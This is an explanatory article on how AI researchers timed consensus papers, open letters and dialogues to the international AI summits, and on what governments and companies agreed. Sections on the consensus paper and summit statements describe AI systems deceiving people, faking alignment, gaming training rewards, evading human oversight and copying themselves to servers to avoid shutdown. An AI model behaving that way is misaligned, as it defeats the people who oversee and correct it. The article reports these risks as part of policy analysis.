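# Scientists' statements and conferences timed to the international AI summits

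## The AI summits and how researchers tried to reach them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and invited researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Many scientists have timed their work to the summits, publishing joint papers and appeals shortly before them and holding conferences in the host cities. Some of them also write the regular evidence assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

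Two open letters preceded the AI summits. In March 2023, researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On 30 May, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the second letter on social media and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

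| Official name | Place and date | Host | Texts for governments to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul and online, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science; Ministerial Statement |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
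| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet |

### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The British government in practice limited the first summit to frontier AI. It announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that the aim was to agree measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as able as the best models of the day, along with some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. This threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now.

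Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who led much of the planning for the Bletchley Park summit, wrote in early October that it would have only about 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Academic and civil society organisations had a generous share of the places for a meeting of heads of government. The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 of them, including the Royal Society, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Algorithmic Justice League.

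Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. A summit declaration of this kind records shared views and intentions and has no legal force. EU member states approved this one explicitly as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023).

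On the second day a smaller group met. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members, which were ten governments, the EU and leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group, which did not include China, agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models, and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report.

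The Seoul summit was smaller. National leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, was signed by the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing session at Bletchley. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China attended but signed neither. Sixteen companies signed a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government announced that, before the next summit, leading developers would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. Researchers had far fewer places than at Bletchley. The UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has only nine academic and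 civil society bodies, six of which had also been on the Bletchley list.

France then hosted a larger summit with a broader subject. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Grand Palais, and the programme covered jobs, energy, investment and AI in the public interest. Three days beforehand, the Council of the EU circulated the text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in which one short paragraph of six dealt with safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement.

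India, the first host from the Global South, moved the summit further from the Bletchley model. More than 20 heads of state attended, and an exhibition held alongside the talks had over 300 exhibitors. The organisers divided the summit into seven pillars, which they called "chakras". One covered the trustworthiness of AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. News On AIR (2026) reports in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration.

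The titles make this shift look more abrupt than it was. Seoul's hosts had already left "Safety" out of the name and put two other goals next to it in the declaration. A simpler reading is that each host ran the summit it wanted. In *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, Digital Watch matched each meeting to the character of its host: existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. Officials told ThePrint that the Swiss chose a plain place name because it suited their ideals of inclusivity and neutrality. The Swiss theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Office of Communications named the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN particle physics laboratory until 2025, as the summit's Delegate. The host's choice matters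 to researchers because it affects how central their subject is. Loss of control over AI, for example, was the main topic at Bletchley but a side topic in New Delhi.

### What a fixed date offers

A summit draws press attention, and reporters need something to write about before the leaders arrive. A warning from well-known scientists is easy to report. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) described a leaked draft of its communiqué in the Bloomberg article *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*.

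Summits also put ministers in one place. The UK government's programme for Seoul, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists a ministers' discussion of the interim scientific report on the second day. To get the same hearing without a summit, the scientists would have needed a meeting in each capital, often with a ministry that had no official responsible for frontier AI.

The third attraction is that governments are negotiating a text. A phrase that enters a declaration can be quoted back at the governments that endorsed it, even though it binds none of them. Here the calendar is less kind than it looks, because governments close the text before the cameras arrive:

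- For Bletchley, the UK published five objectives on 4 September 2023, eight weeks ahead. The leaked draft bore the date 16 October, and officials aimed to settle the final wording by 25 October. EU member states approved the communiqué on 30 October.
- For Seoul, EU delegations discussed drafts on 8 May 2024, and the European Commission submitted final versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit. The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) left room after that only for changes that did not affect the substance of EU positions.
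- For Paris, EU member states completed their endorsement on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the opening, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025).
- For New Delhi, a revised draft reached EU delegations on 10 February 2026, as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows. It already contained the seven pillars, and it described several of the planned initiatives as "voluntary and non-binding".

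An appeal gets the most press coverage when it is published just before a summit, and it can still influence what journalists ask and what ministers discuss. By then, however, it has very little chance of changing the declaration and no chance of changing the agenda. A scientist who wants a particular sentence in the declaration has to reach officials a month or more ahead, probably in private.

### Four ways to use the date

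The easiest method is an independent statement, which researchers publish on their own authority as a paper, open letter or communiqué. They need nobody's permission and can ask for whatever they like, but ministers can ignore them and other researchers can publish the opposite. In the autumn of 2023, one group of scientists warned of extreme risks while another defended open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Both wrote with the Bletchley summit in mind.

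Governments can also commission an assessment from scientists. British officials proposed one in the papers that accompanied the October draft. Academics from different countries would write an annual report on the state of the science, summarising only existing research, and countries at the summit would nominate experts to the panel. A commissioned report gives scientists readers who have asked for it and a reserved place on the next summit's agenda, but governments set its scope and choose its advisers.

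Organisers of a separate conference in the host city can pick their own speakers and subjects and reach officials and journalists who are travelling to the summit anyway, but ministers have no obligation to meet them. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a researchers' association, held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, in the week before the summit.

Researchers who join the host's official programme benefit from the host's name and reach some of its audience, but the host decides which science belongs on the programme. France ran Science Days on the same two dates as the association's conference, and India held a research symposium during its summit week. Before Bletchley, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute hosted discussions that the UK government treated as part of its preparations. Switzerland plans a series of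 preparatory events, called the "Road to Geneva", that will be open to researchers.

Some of the same people used more than one of these methods. Bengio signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and five months later agreed to chair the governments' report. When one person has several ways to reach the same officials, it is hard to tell which one worked.

### Where influence can show

Scientists' influence on the agenda is visible when a host takes up a subject they had pressed on it and says so. Sunak's government came close to this. In its June announcement, which Business News Wales reprinted as *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the government mentioned a warning from leading experts the week before. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave at the Royal Society six days before Bletchley. This is good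 evidence that the scientists helped him justify the summit. It is weaker evidence that he would not have held one without them, because he also wanted Britain to lead the field.

Scientists may also affect the wording of a declaration, or the commitments that companies and states make. The Seoul ministers planned to work with academia and others to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. We can check both where a commitment like this came from and whether anyone kept it. Lasting institutions are the fourth place to look for scientists' influence, and probably the most valuable, because the hosts' interests have changed so quickly. Bengio's report has continued even though the government that commissioned it has left office and the summit has dropped "Safety" from its name.

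Similar wording is the easiest evidence to misread when judging whether a scientists' appeal influenced a summit. The Bletchley Declaration of early November 2023 warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but British officials had already written "significant, even catastrophic, harm" in a draft dated 16 October, which they sent out with the proposal for a scientific panel. An appeal published after that date, such as one from the last week of October, cannot have been the source of either the warning or the proposal.

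The final declaration used softer language than the draft. The draft referred to the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, and the declaration to the "most significant" ones. British officials had also written in the draft that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", but governments replaced that passage with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It is not clear from the two texts who asked for these changes. Fortune (2023) described a "flurry of lobbying" before the summit, so many parties could have requested them.

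A match in wording is therefore weak evidence of influence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the scientists published before officials wrote their draft, if a person or document connects the two, and if the phrase was not already in general use. By late 2023, nearly all phrases about AI risk were in general use.

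## The consensus paper on extreme AI risks, issued before Bletchley and before Seoul

Twenty-four researchers released a short paper on the dangers of advanced AI on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley Park summit. They published a revised version, with a twenty-fifth author, in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The two releases help us trace the paper's influence, because we can compare what the researchers wanted before each summit with what governments and companies later agreed to.

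Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called the first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a "short consensus paper". A consensus paper contains only what all its authors accept, so its influence comes more from who signed it than from new ideas. TIME reported that the recommendations "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts. The paper was the group's answer to governments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the authors, told TIME that governments now understood the risks were real and were asking AI researchers what to do.

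The October version came too late to change much in the Bletchley Declaration, because British officials had already sent out their draft. The authors were more open about aiming the second release at the Seoul summit. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release for the *Science* version, the engineering professor Philip Torr said it was "time to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

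### The authors and their interests

Three of the authors, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The group also included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics who died before the *Science* version came out. The computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell joined for that version.

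The paper's moderate tone helped to widen the group. The roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who had signed neither of the open letters from earlier in 2023, told TIME that the paper's cautious optimism was closer to his own view.

Four authors worked at Chinese institutions. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Qiqi Gao was at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Tsinghua later published the *Science* text alongside a Chinese translation. In the English text of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that governments must be prepared to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems. The Chinese version uses a general word for "manage" instead, and it omits whistleblower protections and incident reporting from a list of things regulators should require. The translators may just have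 been abridging, since they shortened other passages too. Still, anyone who read only the Chinese version saw milder demands than those the four authors had signed.

Several authors declared ties to industry or government. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. David Krueger had been a research director at the British government's Foundation Model Task Force in 2023 and joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit, in 2024. Russell told TIME that the group wanted to offer thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests", and the qualifier "reasonably" is fair given these ties. Krueger's post matters most to the question of influence because it shows that at least one author had worked inside the government that hosted Bletchley and co-hosted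 Seoul.

### From fast progress to loss of control

The *Science* version, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", began its argument with the speed of AI development. It estimated that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Technology companies also had the cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and AI was starting to speed up AI research by helping with programming and chip design. According to the paper, there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. It did not predict a date, but asked governments to take seriously the possibility of AI that outperforms people in many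 critical fields "within this decade or the next".

The next step concerns autonomous systems, which work towards a goal by taking actions themselves, for example by operating a computer. Someone could give such a system a harmful goal on purpose. The authors were at least as worried about developers who mean well, because training can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward used to train a system usually captures only part of what its developers want. A system rewarded for answers that people rate highly, for example, may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Second, training data never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue some other goal in new circumstances.

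"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" warned that people might not always be able to contain an AI with the wrong goal by switching it off. Computer worms have long spread and evaded detection without any intelligence, and AI was improving at hacking, social manipulation and planning. A capable system could win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to servers around the world. Companies, governments and armies could also hand over important roles for the sake of efficiency, so it might not even need to do this. The October version explained that competition could push them to hand over these roles, because an organisation that insists on expensive human checks may lose to a competitor that does not. The paper warned that losing control of AI could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction.

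The paper describes each step in the chain with "may" or "could" and gives no probability for the whole. It argues for acting now on the grounds that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely can therefore still accept the conclusion. To reject it, a critic has to show either that the risk is negligible or that the preparations are very expensive.

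"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" also argued that safety research was lagging, with only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications about safety. This share is a rough measure of effort because it leaves out companies' unpublished work and counts a minor paper the same as a breakthrough.

### What the authors asked for

The paper's simplest demand was that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is a share of spending, so it can't be compared directly with the 1 to 3%, which is a share of publications. The third covers a wide range of work, including reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse. It was not based on the cost of the research needed. The paper described it as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, and Hadfield called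 it "the minimum".

Most of the paper's other demands were for legislation. It called for expert regulators with far more staff and money. The Oxford press release compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Under the paper's proposals, regulators would require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and register key information about their most advanced systems. Developers would also be legally liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

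Outside auditors would get access from the start of a model's development. They would have "white box" access, meaning they could examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers, and they could fine-tune it, or train it further, to see what else it can do. The paper argues for this access because ordinary tests can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but can't establish that it lacks one. A model that doesn't show the ability in one test may still show it in a slightly different setting.

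The same weakness led them to safety cases, which are already common in aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. The developer lists the hazards, describes the protections and shows why the system will not cross certain red lines. The claims must be specific enough for others to prove wrong. Governments set the limits, employ experts to check the argument and hold the developer liable if its claims turn out false. The developer then has to provide evidence of safety before it can go ahead, instead of the regulator having to find proof of danger before it can act.

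The paper also calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Requirements would be strict if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. Legislators who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can therefore vote for the same law, because those who expect slow progress should also expect the strict rules not to take effect. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control, the paper recommends that governments be ready to license development, limit what the systems may do on their own, and halt development. They should also require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for other states.

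All this would take years to legislate, so the paper calls on major AI companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. In these, a company names in advance the safety measures it will take if its AI shows a particular dangerous ability. For example, it could promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has safeguards against that use. The paper calls for these commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and for regulators to use the best ones as a basis for rules that apply to every company. There is good reason to treat the commitments as a stopgap, because they work only if somebody notices the dangerous ability, and the paper explains that tests can easily miss one.

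### What changed between October and May

The authors kept the core of the paper for *Science*, including the third of research budgets, the if-then commitments, legal liability and licensing. The biggest changes are in the section on governance:

- In October, the authors asked for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment. By May they wanted access for outside auditors from the start of development.
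- Safety cases and automatic triggers appear only in the May version.
- In October, governments were to be ready to "pause development" of exceptionally capable systems. By May they were to be ready to "halt" both development and deployment, and to restrict the systems' autonomy in key roles in society.
- The estimate that 1 to 3% of publications concern safety is new in May, as are the growth rates for investment, chips and algorithms.
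- The authors expanded their list of research problems from five to nine. The additions include ways to test whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

The paper's description of what governments had done also changed. The October version said that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines, finance or nuclear energy. The May version cited the Bletchley Declaration and credited China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with "important initial steps", but said that these plans fell "critically short". In this case the summit influenced the scientists. Once governments had made a start, the scientists could no longer simply ask for action, and they moved on to more exact and demanding proposals.

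### What Seoul produced the next day

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. Ministers added their own statement on thresholds the next day.

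| What the authors wanted | What companies promised | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Continual investment in assessing and reducing risk, with no amount | Cooperation on safety research, with no amount |
| Access for outside auditors from the start of development | To consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations |
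| Safety cases, judged against limits that governments set | To assess their own models against limits they set themselves, with outside input | No requirement for developers to prove safety |
| Strict legal requirements that apply automatically at capability milestones | Published thresholds for intolerable risk | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Government power to license and halt development | Not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Recognition of their role in establishing frameworks for managing risk |
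| Liability, incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws | Monitoring of incidents as one possible joint step |
| Detailed if-then commitments under independent scrutiny | Published safety frameworks, with an account of how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Leaders "note" the companies' commitments |

The Seoul summit came closer to meeting the paper's demand for if-then commitments than any of its other demands. This was the only demand the authors had addressed to companies, and they wanted the commitments only until regulation was ready. Where they had asked for laws, they mostly got voluntary promises or plans for more talks.

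The companies' promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" in the extreme case resembles the power to halt development that the paper recommended for governments, but the Seoul text leaves the decision to the companies. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has crossed them and whether its safeguards are good enough. It may change its approach later if it explains why in public, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. One clause gives outsiders some leverage, because the companies accepted that it "should be possible to assess" whether they have breached a threshold. A threshold too vague to check would therefore break the commitment.

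The ministers were more specific about danger than governments had been at Bletchley. In their statement, which the Australian government published, they named two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. Six months earlier, governments had described this second danger only as "unintended issues of control". The ministers' list is much closer to the scenario in the paper, although the paper refers to "autonomous self-replication" and the ministers used a term common among people who test AI models.

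In its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK Government described the ministers' plan as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. That was generous, because the ministers did not promise to adopt any thresholds or to act when a model crossed one. Four academics from China co-wrote the paper and a Chinese company signed the commitments, but the Chinese government did not join the ministers' text.

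### Where the if-then idea came from

The *Science* version came out one day before the companies' announcement and two days before the ministers' statement, too late to shape either text. If the paper influenced the wording, it must have done so through the October version, which had already called on companies to make if-then commitments.

The idea was already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, five weeks before the paper. Anthropic promised to pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In remarks for the Bletchley summit, the company credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting such policies, and described each of its own safety levels as having an "if-then structure". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic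 welcomed the fact that the British government had also "advocated" for such policies.

Later accounts largely agree. The newsletter Transformer credited the concept to METR, which evaluates AI models, to the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and to the British government, "among others". METR compared the Seoul commitments with the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, and found the same main elements in all three. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) traces similar ideas to discussions at Bletchley and at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. So companies, evaluators and the co-host of the Seoul summit all had the idea before they could have got it from the paper.

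In the UK Government's announcement of the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, officials wrote that the commitments built on agreements at Bletchley, voluntary commitments to the US government and the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct. They did not mention the paper. OpenAI's representative referred to the company's own framework from the year before. The scientific document that the ministers in Seoul acknowledged was the interim report that Bengio had chaired for them.

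However, three of the paper's authors, Bengio, Zhang and Hadfield, welcomed the commitments in the same British announcement, so officials had presumably approached them before the news was public. This is evidence that they had a working relationship with the government, but it is unclear whether they advised on the text or only supplied quotations afterwards. Tony Gaffney, head of the Canadian AI institute where five of the authors held positions, expected the recommendations to be "on the table" at the Global AI Forum in South Korea. He said so before the forum took place, in the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024).

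I think the paper had almost no direct effect on the Seoul commitments. Its authorship probably did more, by making if-then commitments respectable. If only Anthropic and its allies had supported the idea, it would have looked like one company's product. Because three Turing Award winners and four scholars from China backed it, officials could present it as what the field wanted.

The three welcomes also differ in emphasis. The day before the summit, Russell said that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". The next day, Hadfield described a voluntary code as a significant step towards "tangible and effective regulation". Bengio's position was somewhere between theirs. He was pleased that companies had promised to halt models that present extreme risks, but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to follow.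 All three positions are compatible with the paper, in which if-then commitments come first and law later replaces them. But a government that wanted to stop at the voluntary stage could cite Hadfield's statement without mentioning Russell's.

### Objections and replies

As soon as the October version came out, some AI developers and commentators warned that licensing would protect large companies from competition, because they could obtain a licence more easily than small ones. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models. Russell called it "utter nonsense on stilts". He pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants still open every year.

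Bengio's reply works for small companies, which would not need a licence, and for cost, since a company that can pay for a billion-dollar supercomputer can pay for an application. Delay is a harder problem, and neither man addressed it. A newcomer trying to catch up might lose more from waiting for approval than from paying the fee. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) reported that businesses also feared regulation would stifle innovation. Russell dismissed this as "ridiculous". Frank Hutter, a co-author from Freiburg, gave a more useful answer in the Oxford press release. He wanted more AI research, with rules that make safety profitable for companies and keep barriers low for academics who study less capable open models.

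Anne Bouverot, who led the organisation of the Paris summit, dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer's *Leaked*. Jeff Clune, another co-author, had answered this objection in May 2024 by saying that spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet had all gone from science fiction to reality within years. His examples show that strange predictions can come true, but plenty of others never did. The authors gave a better answer in the paper itself. They admitted that researchers had seen some of the failures they feared "only in theory or lab experiments", but argued that waiting for real-world proof would leave no time to prepare.

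If-then commitments have also drawn criticism from people who want stronger measures. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment drafted in 2020 that would have required a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with their goals. Its writer argued that models had since done such things or come close, so companies should stop as if they had made the promise. It is easy to choose triggers in hindsight that AI has already met, and no company ever agreed to these. But the example shows that behaviour that would have seemed alarming a few years ago can look normal by the time it arrives, and a company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. The consensus paper called for detailed commitments under independent scrutiny to prevent this, but the Seoul signatories left that part of its if-then proposal largely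 to their own discretion.

### The commitments and thresholds after Seoul

When the Carnegie Endowment published its paper in September 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had relatively detailed frameworks. The other signatories had until the Paris summit to produce theirs. More organisations joined in the meantime, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them as of 7 February 2025.

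The ministers' plan for thresholds fared worse. They had hoped for proposals by the Paris summit, but Transformer obtained a draft of the summit statement that contained nothing about thresholds, not even a plan to continue the work. In the draft, dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened, governments would merely "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. Researchers discussed thresholds at the official science conference in Paris, but the ministers had moved on to other subjects. Their promise had depended on the next host's willingness to keep it, and France had different priorities.

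The Seoul commitments have no end date, so in 2026 they still apply to the companies that signed them, but the text gives no government the power to enforce them. The estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety is more than two years old and is no guide to the current share. The need for governance has meanwhile grown. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* described the risks of frontier AI as "rapidly becoming real-world challenges" and called for a coordinated response.

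## The Ditchley Park statement by Chinese and Western scientists

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who co-wrote the consensus paper, also convened a private meeting of Chinese and Western AI experts at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. They called it the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The group released a joint statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. FAR AI, the American non-profit that organised the meeting, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that one purpose was to "inform intergovernmental processes".

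The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao and Zhang at Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI. The British signatories included Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence.

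Diplomats call this kind of meeting track II. Participants may know people in government, but they speak for themselves and cannot negotiate. On the day the statement came out, Guest, Aird and Heide published *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), a paper advising organisers of such meetings. Fynn Heide had handled the press for Ditchley and now runs the organisation behind the dialogues. The three recommended keeping individual remarks confidential, so that people can speak freely, and considering a public summary afterwards. They recommended the summary because American and Chinese developers might each skip safety measures if they expect the other side to skip them too. A text signed by experts from both countries gives each side less reason to expect this.

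### What the signatories wanted

The group believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Their demands went well beyond anything on the table at Bletchley:

- Governments should require registration whenever someone creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives.
- They should monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
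- Frontier developers should undergo independent audits of their security and their models' safety. They should also give the authorities their risk assessments, risk policies and predictions of how their systems will behave.
- Governments should define red lines. If a system crosses one, its operators must shut it down immediately, along with every copy.
- Developers should satisfy regulators that a system will not cross these lines before they deploy it and, for the most advanced models, during training.
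- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion.
- Countries should create an international coordination process and a global network of safety institutions.

The spending figure matches the one in the previous week's consensus paper, although that paper's figure also covered work on ethical use. The shutdown rule was more unusual and is hard to apply to open models. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no government can be sure of finding every copy, and registration helps only with owners who comply. The group also did not define the red lines.

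The Chinese version is stronger than the English in places. It says that AI "will" pose an existential risk, where the English says "may". It also says that developers "must" satisfy regulators to obtain approval, where the English says they "should" satisfy them. Tsinghua's translation of the consensus paper had softened the original, but the stronger wording here suggests that the Chinese signatories were not trying to tone the message down at home.

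### China's route to Bletchley

Britain had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported. By 19 September it had invited China (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*). James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect the public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). The former prime minister Liz Truss urged Rishi Sunak to reconsider, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) describes wide criticism from within Sunak's party.

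China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening session, called for AI to remain under human control, and asked for developing countries to have a greater say. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its delegation also issued a statement that put "equal emphasis on development and security", as quoted in Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry*.

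The dates rule out most ways the scientists could have brought this about. Britain invited China before the Ditchley meeting, and EU member states had approved the final declaration the day before the scientists published their statement. In his remarks on human control, Wu cited an official source, the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October. That initiative had already called for AI to stay under human control and for risk-based testing, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI.

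The scientists may still have influenced China's role in the summit privately. In late September the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, was still "working through" what part China would play, so this was undecided shortly before they met. Some people went to both events. Several Chinese academics attending Bletchley had signed the statement, according to a Financial Times article quoted in the LessWrong post *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They could have reassured officials in Beijing, or given Sunak an answer to Truss, but nobody has produced a document or an official's account showing that they did. Concordia AI, whose chief executive attended the summit, covered both events in one newsletter without connecting them.

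Later events also suggest that the Ditchley dialogue probably did little to cause China's participation at Bletchley. The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, had much more involvement from Chinese officials. If such meetings made it easier for China to sign summit texts, China should have been more likely to sign in Seoul ten weeks later. It attended that summit but signed neither government text.

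### Five dialogues, one timed to an AI summit

| Dialogue | What the statement added | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration, audits and shutdown at red lines | Released the day before Bletchley |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Five specific red lines, with market access as the means of enforcement | Ten weeks before Seoul |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency plans, safety cases and research on verification | Five months before Paris |
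| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Evidence of deception by existing AI systems | The day before China's World AI Conference |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Detailed measures against cyberattacks and biological misuse | Two months after New Delhi |

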